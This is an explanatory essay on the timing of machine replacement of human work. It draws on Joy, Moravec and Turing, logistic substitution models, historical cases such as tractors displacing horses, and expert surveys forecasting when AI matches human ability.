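# Gradual or Abrupt Replacement of Humans by Machines, and What the Timing Means for People Alive Now

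## Two pictures of the same replacement, and the quantities that separate them

The replacement of humans by machines is the prospect that machines will take over the work and decisions that people now handle, first in some occupations and eventually in nearly all. Successor technology means machines that could do this and so compete with people for their role. Parity is the point at which such machines can do nearly all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people can. Since the first electronic computers ran in the 1940s, computer scientists have disagreed about when replacement will happen as much as about whether it will. Some picture a change so slow that no single generation would notice much of it, while others picture an abrupt change over a few years around the middle of this century, within the working lives of people already born.

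Both pictures appear in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine. Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had helped design three families of microprocessor. In the autumn of 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil expected people to come close to immortality by merging with robotic technology. This alarmed Joy, and soon afterwards he read a harsher view in a book by Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University.

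Moravec argued that species almost never survive a meeting with a superior competitor, and he likened people to the marsupials of South America, which lost out to northern mammals within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, robot industries would harm people without attacking them, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford what they need to live. But he thought governments could use taxes to keep people in comfort on the proceeds of robot labour, "perhaps for a long while". On Joy's reading, Moravec still expected the robots to succeed us eventually.

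Over dinner, Joy told his worries to Danny Hillis, cofounder of Thinking Machines Corporation, whose knowledge of the physical and information sciences he respected above anyone else's. Hillis was used to long spans of time, having started the Long Now Foundation, which was building a clock meant to run for 10,000 years. He replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

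Joy records this as Hillis's answer to Kurzweil, not to Moravec. Hillis was talking about people who turn themselves into machines piece by piece, and he had already said that he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Gradual change is reassuring in that case because, at least in principle, a person who chooses to replace parts of himself can stop at any stage. Someone who loses work or land because a cheaper machine outbids him can't stop the process, however slowly it happens.

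Even the merger worried Joy, who doubted that the result would be human in any sense we understand. He also distrusted the habit of getting used to things, and blamed public calm about the new technologies partly on "our bias toward instant familiarity and unquestioning acceptance". He thought a series of small advances, each sensible by itself, could add up to great power and great danger. The passage that had troubled him most in Kurzweil's book made a similar point and turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski described people adapting at every step, handing decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until they are trapped, because the system is too complex for anyone to run and switching it off would amount to suicide. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

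Joy also thought that the breakthrough to self-replicating robots could come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had. Until 1999 he had assumed that computing power might stop growing around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that the growth could continue for another thirty years, so that by 2030 there would be machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. An intelligent robot seemed possible by then, and from there it was "only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. This is a forecast about hardware. Joy said little about how anyone would write the software, and admitted that in his own work he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine.

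### Turing's two dates

Half a century before Joy, Alan Turing treated hardware and software separately in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a radio talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May of that year. He also gave very different dates for two events that later writers tend to merge. The talk was the third of five by British computing pioneers, a series that *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) recounts from the surviving transcripts. In the first, Douglas Hartree had warned listeners that a computer carries out its instructions blindly, without thinking. Turing thought it "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains, at least for what they might become.

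His nearer date was for conversation. He thought it probable that at the end of the century someone could program a machine to answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was replying. He imagined something like an oral examination, but typed, so that the quality of the voice would not matter. The machine would probably need to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, unless storage techniques improved, and in 1951 nobody knew what program to put into it.

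Turing's more distant date was for machines overtaking us. If a machine can think, he said, it might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" Pigs or rats might in theory supersede us too, but people don't worry about that because they expect it to take several million years, if it happens at all. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote". *Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) quotes his estimate from the text of the talk: "If it comes at all it will almost certainly be within the next millennium."

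That sentence sets a conditional outer limit. If machines ever overtake people, they will almost certainly have done so by about 2950. This is not a forecast of slow change, since a machine that overtook people in 2030 would satisfy it as well as one that did so in 2900. It also leaves open how long the overtaking would last once it had begun. Turing touched on that in a different talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), which he gave on a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once the method of machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Proudfoot's article joins the line about the millennium to another remark, that we should then have to expect the machines to take control, but those words do not occur in the May broadcast. She hears gentle but partly serious mockery in much of what Turing said about the danger,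 which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one phrase.

Whether Turing's nearer date was right depends on which test he meant. Copeland, in *How Did Alan Turing Propose to Test Whether a Computer Can Think?*, dismisses as an urban myth the idea that Turing expected machines to pass his test by the year 2000. He cites a remark from 1952, when Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. But in his 1951 talk, Turing did name the end of the century. The two remarks can be reconciled only if Turing had an easier test in mind in 1951, or had become more cautious within a year. As the end of the century approached, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, thought a machine would pass within the next 50 years.

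Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that language models have now passed the test. If he is right, the date Turing gave in 1951 was about two decades too early, and the date he gave in 1952 was at least a quarter of a century too late. Gonçalves treats the test as a thought experiment and does not base his claim on a controlled trial with judges. He argues that these models meet the standard of proof Turing cared about because they learn from experience instead of reciting answers that a programmer has stored.

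Even a machine that clearly passed the test would fall well short of parity. The test is typed, so it leaves out everything that people do with their hands, and Turing hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies. The test also doesn't measure cost, so a machine that converses perfectly could pass it and still replace no workers because it costs more to run than a person's wage.

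### Four quantities

Joy, Moravec, Hillis and Turing were answering different questions. Separating those questions removes much of the disagreement between the slow picture and the fast one, and four quantities are enough to separate them.

The arrival date is the year in which machines reach parity, which Joy put at roughly 2030. Korb, treating the same prospect as a software project, thought 500 years was a far more reasonable figure for modelling the human brain than a deadline of 2029, though he conceded that in Turing's time he might have said the same about the Internet. Forecasters define parity differently, so they can give dates decades apart without disagreeing about what any machine will be able to do.

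Takeoff speed is how quickly machine capability rises from somewhat below human level to far above it. Turing's remark about our feeble powers concerns takeoff speed, as does Joy's small step from one intelligent robot to a species of them. Takeoff speed describes only the machines. A system in a laboratory could go from mediocre to superhuman in a month without any employer changing anything.

Replacement time is the number of years a new competitor needs to go from 10% to 90% of the role it takes over. This range excludes the beginning and end of the change, which tend to be slow because a few enthusiasts start very early and a few holdouts never switch. Counting from the first machine to the last human worker would make almost any replacement look slow. Replacement time also measures who fills the role, which is separate from whether the people who used to fill it survive. Moravec's taxes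 would keep humans alive and comfortable on robot output after the robots had taken all the work, so they would lengthen the survival of the species without changing the replacement time for its labour.

Another quantity is the pace at which people adjust, which Hillis was relying on and which can be measured in careers or generations. A career lasts about 40 years, and within one a person can retrain perhaps once or twice, at some cost. A generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and adjustment between generations is much easier because the young can train for different work from the start. "Gradual" in Hillis's sense therefore has to mean gradual compared with a career or a generation. A replacement time of 120 years is three careers, or between four and five generations. A replacement time of four years is a tenth of a career, and most people working when the replacement began would still be years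 from retirement when it ended.

None of these quantities determines the others. Machines might reach parity in 2045 and then take a century to spread, because people have to build them, pay for them and get permission to use them. They might also arrive late and spread fast. Hillis, in Joy's account, gave a view about pace but no date, while Joy's date of 2030 leaves the replacement time open.

### Four cases

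The table varies both the arrival date and how suddenly the change happens. Replacement is sudden if it takes much less time than a career, and gradual if it takes several generations. Takeoff speed has no separate column because a fast takeoff makes sudden replacement more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

| | Sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| **Near arrival** (around 2050) | Machines match people around mid-century and take over most work within a few years | Machines match people around mid-century and take over the work across several generations |
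| **Distant arrival** (centuries away or more) | Little changes for centuries, then most work passes to machines within a few years | Machines approach and displace people over many centuries or millennia |

Public argument mostly contrasts "abruptly around mid-century" with "over millennia", which are opposite corners of the table. If arrival is near but change is gradual, today's schoolchildren will live to see machines able to do almost any job, but most of them will retire from work that people still do, and the replacement will end some time after 2150. If arrival is distant but change is sudden, people will go on working for another five hundred years, and then one generation, with no more experience of such a change than ours, will lose nearly all its work within a decade.

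Turing's remarks, taken together, are compatible with that last case, since he allowed up to a thousand years for the danger to arrive but thought machines would soon surpass humans once they could think. Joy feared the near and sudden case, reached through many small steps that nobody would think to refuse. Hillis is harder to place because the gradual change he described could begin soon or late, and he was content with it either way.

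For people alive now, the arrival date (the rows) matters before the replacement time (the columns). A child born in 2026 who lives to 90 will die in 2116, so a distant arrival, whether sudden or gradual, would affect other people. If arrival is near, the effect on people alive now depends almost entirely on the replacement time. The same machines arriving in the same year could shrink occupations slowly, as older workers leave and young people avoid them, or could take away people's livelihoods in the middle of their careers.

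## How long a stronger competitor takes to displace a weaker one

The replacement time depends on how much faster the newcomer grows than the incumbent. Suppose the newcomer's numbers grow at a continuous rate *a* per year and the incumbent's at a rate *b*, and call the difference *s* = *a* − *b*. The numbers can count animals, machines, horsepower or hours of work, so long as both sides use the same unit. After *t* years the ratio of newcomer to incumbent has grown by a factor of exp(*st*), whether the two together are expanding or shrinking. When the newcomer holds 10% of the role that ratio is 1 to 9, and when it holds 90% the ratio is 9 to 1. The ratio therefore has to grow 81-fold, which takes

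*T* = ln(81) / *s* ≈ 4.4 / *s*.

The same rule can describe the newcomer's share, *x*, instead of the ratio:

d*x*/d*t* = *s* · *x* · (1 − *x*).

This is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve. The product *x*(1 − *x*) is small when either competitor is rare, so the curve is nearly flat at both ends. It is steepest at the midpoint, where the newcomer gains *s*/4 of the whole role each year.

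A newcomer with an advantage of 1% per 25-year generation has an *s* of 0.0004 a year and a replacement time of about 11,000 years, or 440 generations. Even at the midpoint, when its share rises fastest, someone who lived to 80 would see that share grow by less than one percentage point. If *s* is 0.4 a year, the replacement time falls to 11 years, and at the midpoint the newcomer gains ten percentage points a year. Both newcomers eventually win completely. A replacement that lasted one 40-year career would require an *s* of 0.11 a year.

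The same arithmetic gives the time a newcomer takes to reach 10%. If *s* is 0.4, a newcomer that starts with a millionth of the role needs 29 years to get there. Its share stays below 1% for the first 23 of those years, so even a fast replacement can be hard to notice for two decades. Because *s* compares growth rates rather than quality, a machine that is far better than a person but very slow to build could have a small *s*.

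### Seventeen substitutions

John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric applied this equation to industry in *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (1971). They assumed that a new product competes with an old one to meet the same need, that a substitution will go to completion once it has passed the first few per cent, and that *s* stays constant. Under these assumptions, the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*) plotted against time is a straight line, so a forecaster can extend it from a few early points.

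Fisher and Pry tried it on seventeen substitutions and found that the points lay close to such lines. Detergent took under nine years to replace soap in the United States, while synthetic rubber and synthetic fibres each needed 58 years against their natural rivals. Other researchers have found much the same shape, and *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) calls this evidence well known and traces it back to Edwin Mansfield's work in 1961. The pattern also appears outside technology. Grübler begins *Time for a Change* with the Cistercian monasteries, which grew from a single abbey founded in 1098 to about 740, nearly half of them founded between 1125 and 1155.

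*Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, collects estimates of typical replacement times from earlier work. In a survey of 265 innovations, most replacements took between 15 and 30 years, which means an *s* of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Steam locomotives took 54 years, diesels took 25, and hybrid corn took between 4 and 12, depending on the region.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because each line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its midpoint, and nearly any smooth rise from low to high will pass close to a logistic curve if both are free. Fisher and Pry also picked substitutions that were already succeeding, so their data leave out products that reached 5% and then failed. The model did worse at forecasting, which is a harder test than fitting. Fisher and Pry predicted from early data that the basic oxygen furnace would replace the open-hearth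 furnace in steelmaking in about ten years, but Manuelli and Seshadri cite later figures of more than 20 years for oxygen furnaces.

### Moravec's marsupials

In the passage that Joy quotes, Moravec says that northern mammals crossed the new Panama isthmus and displaced the marsupials within a few thousand years because they had "slightly more effective metabolisms" and better reproductive and nervous systems. The equation makes that timescale look reasonable, since replacement in 3,000 years requires an *s* of about 0.0015 a year, which is an advantage of less than 1% per generation for an animal that breeds at age five.

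The fossils show a far slower process. The isthmus closed around 3 million years ago, according to *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, but animals had begun crossing long before then. *In the Wake of Invasion* dates a relative of the raccoon in South America to about 7.3 million years ago. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*, analysed nearly 20,000 fossil finds and placed the whole interchange between about 10 million years ago and the end of the last ice age. The number of native South American genera (groups of closely related species) fell by 52% over the 2.7 million years of the Pliocene epoch.

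Their estimates also allow a rough calculation of *s*. In the Pliocene, native genera went extinct faster than new ones appeared, for a net rate of −0.20, while genera of northern origin grew at +0.56. If those rates are per genus per million years, *s* is 0.76 per million years and the replacement time is nearly 6 million years, about two thousand times Moravec's. In the Pleistocene, the next epoch, the difference between the rates fell to 0.25, which would lengthen the replacement time to almost 18 million years. The calculation has three weaknesses, though no plausible correction for them would reduce millions of years to thousands. It leaves out new arrivals from the north, which were most frequent in the Pleistocene, and the margins of error on the immigrants' rates are wide. A count of genera can also miss cases where one species quickly displaced another locally.

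It is also doubtful that competition was the main reason the natives died out. The natives that best fit Moravec's story are the sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of the marsupials, one of which had sabre teeth like the northern cats. They died out between 4.5 and 3.3 million years ago. *No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which the southern sabre-tooth and two northern ones left fossils. One northern species lived in different conditions from the southern animal. The other tolerated similar conditions, but no one has found it in Argentina, the only place where the southern species occurs. The evidence is thin, because only 20 finds of the southern species exist. But it agrees with studies that trace high extinction rates among the sparassodonts back 16 or 17 million years, long before any northern cat arrived.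 *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* also found that the diversity of northern carnivores had no effect on how fast sparassodonts went extinct.

Carrillo and colleagues suggest other causes for the native mammals' decline, including a cooler, drier climate and perhaps a meteorite that struck the Pampas about 3.3 million years ago. They also think the native grazing animals may have been easy prey because they had never faced northern predators. In their account, many of the newcomers moved into places that were already empty. In an interview with Azar (2020), Carrillo called the idea that southern mammals were less competitive "over-simplified".

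More than half of South America's living mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, so Moravec was right about the direction of the change. But his example is no evidence of a fast replacement, and only weak evidence that a better competitor caused it.

### Neanderthals and the first farmers

The replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans is a case closer to Moravec's few thousand years. Tom Higham and colleagues, in *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (2014), used improved radiocarbon dating to show that Neanderthals had disappeared from Europe by about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans for 2,600 to 5,400 years. If the overlap roughly equals the replacement time, modern humans had an advantage of 2% to 4% per generation, which was too small for anyone alive then to detect.

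Modern humans may have had no advantage over Neanderthals. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) built a model in which the two populations were equally capable and small bands died out at random. Modern humans nearly always ended up with the whole territory, because more of them kept arriving from Africa while nobody replenished the Neanderthals. Fitting the logistic equation to this outcome would still give a positive *s*, because the equation describes which population grew, not why. The Neanderthals did not vanish entirely, since most people outside Africa get between 1% and 2% of their DNA from them.

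Farming moved across Europe at about the same pace, for a different reason. It reached Greece nearly 9,000 years ago and Britain about 6,000 years ago. In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza measured its advance at about one kilometre a year. Ron Pinhasi, Joaquim Fort and Ammerman (2005) later used 735 archaeological sites to estimate 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year. Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza explained the speed by treating farming as a wave, in which farmers multiply where they are and some of their children in each generation settle a short distance away. In the simplest version the front moves at 2√(*aD*), where *a* is the farmers' rate of growth and *D* measures how far people move. With growth of 3% a year and a *D* of 15 square kilometres a year, the front covers 1.3 kilometres a year.

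Growth of 3% a year would let farmers take over any one valley in about 150 years. Europe took twenty times as long because the farmers had to spread across it on foot. The time a replacement takes across a continent or an economy therefore depends on both how fast the takeover is in each place and how long it takes to begin there. Distance alone does not explain some of the delays. Farmers who had settled in northern Germany did not expand into southern Scandinavia, where people lived well from fishing and hunting seals, for more than a thousand years.

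### Horses and tractors

The replacement of farm horses in the United States is the best-measured case and took about as long as a working life. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimated the shares of pulling power on American farms that came from tractors and from horses and mules. The table gives the tractors' share, with the value of *s* that each decade's change implies.

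| Year | Tractors' share of farm pulling power | *s* per year over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 10.8% | – |
| 1930 | 40.0% | 0.17 |
| 1940 | 64.8% | 0.10 |
| 1950 | 87.7% | 0.14 |
| 1960 | 96.6% | 0.14 |

Over the forty years, *s* averages 0.14, which gives a replacement time of 32 years. Replacement takes longer when measured by the share of farms with a tractor, which was 3.6% in 1920 and still only 81% in 1969. This is because large farms bought tractors first, and many small ones hired a neighbour's or did without.

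Early tractors were huge and good for little except ploughing. A farmer who bought one still needed horses to cultivate between rows of growing corn and to haul loads. The Farmall of 1924 could do the cultivating, and tractors could do the hauling after manufacturers put rubber tyres on them in the 1930s. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Most farms could not do without them until the early 1940s.

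Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. Because the existing horses could work for years, falling demand lowered their price rather than their number, and by 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half what it had been in 1915. Tractors also freed land that had grown feed, which made hay and oats cheaper. As Olmstead and Rhode put it, the tractor "made its major rival more competitive in the short run". Breeders reacted much sooner than the statistics on horses suggest. They compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing a colt, a ratio that Olmstead and Rhode were tempted to call "Dobbin's q". When it collapsed in the early 1920s, they bred far fewer foals, but the horses already born went on working for years.

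Manuelli and Seshadri disagree that horse prices mattered much. Their model has none of the usual obstacles to adoption. Farmers can rent tractors, horses and land freely, and they always choose the cheapest mix. Given actual prices and wages, the model reproduces the tractor's slow spread quite closely. Holding horse prices at their 1910 level made hardly any difference, because the horse itself was a small part of the cost of using one, and most of the rest was labour. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half in the early Depression and then doubled during the 1940s. Farming with horses used so much labour that this last rise made it clearly uneconomic for the first time. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model has about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. Holding tractor quality constant produces a severe shortfall.

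The wage explanation fits the table, since *s* was lowest in the decade when farm labour was cheapest. Still, the result doesn't prove that farmers faced no obstacles. The model smooths prices over five years, which has some of the same effect as delays in adjustment, and after 1940 it predicts a considerably faster decline in horses than actually occurred. Farmers were fond of their animals and kept many of them after buying a machine. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that left American farms in 1940, inspected slaughterhouses took only 6%.

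### Where the equation fails

Fisher and Pry's constant *s* held neither for mammals nor for tractors, and for products there is a reason to expect that. An animal population with a steady breeding advantage keeps gaining until its rival is gone. A product that is cheaper by a steady margin may not, because some buyers have uses for which the old product remains the better choice. Economists summarise this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of new to old rises when the new product becomes 1% cheaper relative to the old. If the relative cost falls at a rate *g* each year, then

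*s* = σ · *g*.

Manuelli and Seshadri estimate σ at about 5.5 for tractor and horse services, so an *s* of 0.14 corresponds to tractor power getting about 2.5% cheaper each year relative to horse power, after accounting for quality and wages. If *g* drops to zero, so does *s*, and the newcomer's share stops changing.

Nuclear power supplied under 4% of electricity in the United States in 1971 and 11% in 1980. A forecaster using Fisher and Pry's method would have drawn a line through those two points and expected nuclear plants to pass 50% before the end of the century and 90% by about 2015. Instead the share levelled off at about 20% around 1990, which the figures for the 1970s gave no way to predict. Oil had become cheap again, and the cost of dealing with nuclear waste had risen.

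The old competitor can also keep a small part of its former role or find a different one. Marsupials still live in South America, and *The latitudinal diversity gradient in South American mammals revisited* analyses them as one of six groups of mammals there. American farms had more horses in 1999 than in 1960, but almost all of them were kept for recreation, so the number of horses now depends on how many people want one.

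Marsupials and horses had no say in the terms of competition, although the horses' owners did. The Horse Association of America campaigned against the tractor and blamed it for the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. People facing successor technology start with much more power than those owners had, because they write the laws on property, tax and licensing. A tax on machines would lower *s* in the equation. A law reserving a fifth of the work for people would have a stronger effect, because it would keep machines from reaching 90% and the replacement could not finish while the law held. But the law would leave *s* unchanged, so the replacement would resume if the law were repealed.

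### What would set the speed for machines

Mammals and farmers could multiply only as fast as they bred, and tractors only as fast as factories built them. Software can multiply much faster. A person needs about twenty years to grow up and learn a trade, and the next person has to learn it again, whereas a program that can do a task can be copied in minutes. Joy warned that "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Copies also travel almost instantly, which removes the travel delay that turned 150 years in one valley into 3,000 years across Europe. The supply of computers and electricity limits the number of copies that can run.

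Falling cost acts through *g*, and its effect depends as much on the nature of the work as on the price. If machine labour got 10% cheaper each year relative to human labour, and the two were as interchangeable as tractors and horses, *s* would be 0.55 and the replacement would take 8 years. Manuelli and Seshadri put σ between tractors and the people who work with them at only about 1.7. At that value, the replacement would take 26 years, because cheaper machines partly complement workers instead of replacing them. A machine that can do nine tenths of a job leaves someone employed for the rest, just as farmers with early tractors still used horses to cultivate corn. Once machines can do the remaining tenth, σ can jump, and *s* rises with it.

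Falling wages could slow the replacement of workers for a while, as falling horse prices slowed the replacement of horses. Workers who compete with a cheap machine may accept less pay and so stay employed longer, but their pay can't keep falling with the machine's cost because they have to buy food.

Among the older cases, hybrid corn and the tractor probably mark the two ends of the likely range. Farmers sow every spring, so they could switch to hybrid seed without buying new equipment or waiting for an old asset to wear out. Software that does office work on computers a firm already owns is in much the same position. A robot that lays bricks or lifts patients has to be designed for each task, manufactured and paid for, so its *s* is more likely to resemble the tractor's.

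## When machines would match people: forecasts from centuries to years

Expert estimates of when machines will match people range from this year to the twenty-fourth century. Part of the spread comes from differences in method. Researchers who judge how far their own field has come tend to get dates centuries away. Those who name a year directly mostly choose the middle of this century, and forecasters who extend recent trends in machine performance usually predict parity within about ten years. Much of the remaining spread comes from different definitions of parity.

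### Centuries, from the pace of the past

The economist Robin Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993 and attended a specialist conference again in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance from its starting point to human ability. A few equally experienced attendees roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked the senior researchers he met the same question.

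If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, it needs another 20(1 − *f*)/*f* years. Melanie Mitchell's answer of 5% for analogical reasoning implies 380 more years, Murray Shanahan's 10% for knowledge representation implies 180, and Claire Cardie's 20% for language processing implies 80. Aaron Dollar's answer of less than 1% for robotic grasping implies about two thousand years or more. Hanson concluded that we probably had "at least a century to go", and maybe many centuries. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), Asya Bergal later converted about fifteen of these answers into dates and got a median of 2392.

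Fifteen people met at conferences are a thin sample, and the median subfield may be the wrong thing to watch. Boi Faltings told Hanson that in constraint satisfaction, his own field, machines had passed human ability twenty years earlier. But the assumption of a constant pace matters most. Suppose a field covered its 5% while its pace was doubling every ten years, and that the doubling continues. The years remaining, *T*, then satisfy

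2^(*T*/10) = 1 + 0.75 · (1 − *f*)/*f*,

which gives 39 years instead of 380. Counted from 2012, that is 2051. Hanson's respondents did not agree on whether anything was speeding up. Of the nine whose view he recorded, four saw acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown.

A 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers much the same question, without requiring twenty years' experience, and 107 usable answers gave a median of 2056. Answers from those with less than ten years in their subfield implied 2044, while answers from the eight people with at least twenty years implied 2162. AI Impacts offers two possible explanations. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that veterans average it with the slow decades before, or newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen. Two-thirds of the respondents thought progress in their subfield was accelerating, which fits the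 first explanation better.

Hanson's tally had puzzled Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) pointed out that researchers asked when human-level AI would arrive said thirty or forty years, although the field's answers about past progress implied centuries. One of her explanations was that the small sample happened to draw on slow subfields, or on people who were hard to impress. The 2016 data give that some support, since both kinds of question led to 2056 in the larger sample. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still put human-level AI at least a century away, and thought progress unlikely to come in lumps big enough to surprise anyone.

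### Two wordings, seventy years apart

An older method is simply to ask people for a date. In 1973 Donald Michie polled British and American computer scientists, and almost all of them thought human-level machines were more than twenty years off, according to a summary quoted by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. They split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years (2023) and longer.

AI Impacts has run the largest modern series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Respondents were randomly assigned one of two descriptions of full human-level performance. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" exists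 when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Both descriptions are close to parity as defined here, and are stricter only because they allow no exceptions.

The combined forecasts gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be little or no later than the first. A gap also appears in other rounds, though it has narrowed.

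| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the seventy-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the occupation group may have allowed for wars and collapses, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Before being asked about all jobs together, the occupation group also dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to go. The jobs they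 named most often were in computing and mathematics, their own field. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date for all jobs.

An earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid human tasks that machines could do. The median respondent gave even odds that machines could do 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50. On those figures, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%.

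The forecasts depended on the form of the answer as well as the event. Half of the 2023 respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and the rest were given years and asked for probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first format gave even odds after 17 years and the second after 34. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers, where the inconsistency is easier to see. Asked in how many years full automation of labour would be as likely as not, the median respondent said 70. Asked how likely it was within 50 years, the median respondent said 10%. A person who held both views would have to think the probability would reach only 10% in the first 50 years, then climb to 50% in the next 20.

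Adamczewski merged the two events and used medians instead of averages, which moved the date of even odds to 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He was unsure that medians were an improvement. He was more confident that a single year hides the disagreement, because the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Asked about the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, respondents mostly thought it either nearly certain or very unlikely, and hardly anyone held the average view. Press coverage has mostly repeated the earlier date, for tasks, and left out the later one. Merging corrects that bias, but if one of the two groups misread its question, the 2073 date is partly based on mistaken answers.

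### Whose opinion the surveys record

The newest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 and supplies the last row of the table above. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in this one, which shortens the expected wait from 45 years to 18. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the details of the sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people answered. They answered in December 2024, more than eighteen months before publication, so the results don't reflect anything machines did in 2025 or 2026. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

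Those staff expect much earlier dates. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with American adults. Over half of the employees thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. Among the employees, 91% thought AI was likely to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030, as did 39% of the public. Employees of an AI company see new systems early, but they also have money and pride invested in them. Much of their work is programming, which these systems do unusually well, so both groups could be roughly right about their own jobs.

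Selection bias can also affect surveys of people outside the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about the field. The only more recent poll is a small one by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews asked about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI existed already, 24% expected it within two years, and just under 4% thought it impossible. The definition leaves out cost and manual work, and a self-selected sample of about a hundred people is weak evidence. However, the earlier surveys did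 not let respondents say that the event they were asked about had already happened.

### Brain-sized computers

Moravec and Kurzweil, whose forecasts alarmed Joy, estimated how much computing a brain does and then predicted when a cheap computer would do as much, without polling anyone.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina's processing. He scaled this up to the size of the whole brain, which gave roughly 10^14 instructions a second, and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. He has long predicted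 human-level machines by 2029.

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time, with graphics cards for home computers performing around 10^14 operations a second by 2022. Kurzweil's was late, since a thousand dollars in 2020 bought less than a hundredth of the computing power he had predicted. Neither result shows when machines will match people, and a home computer with 10^14 operations a second still does not do a person's job. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives the usual objection that AI needs software as well as hardware, and that software looked like the bigger obstacle. The objection is somewhat weaker now, because today's neural networks descend from methods that researchers already had in the 1980s, and Moravec was right that part of what those methods lacked was computing power.

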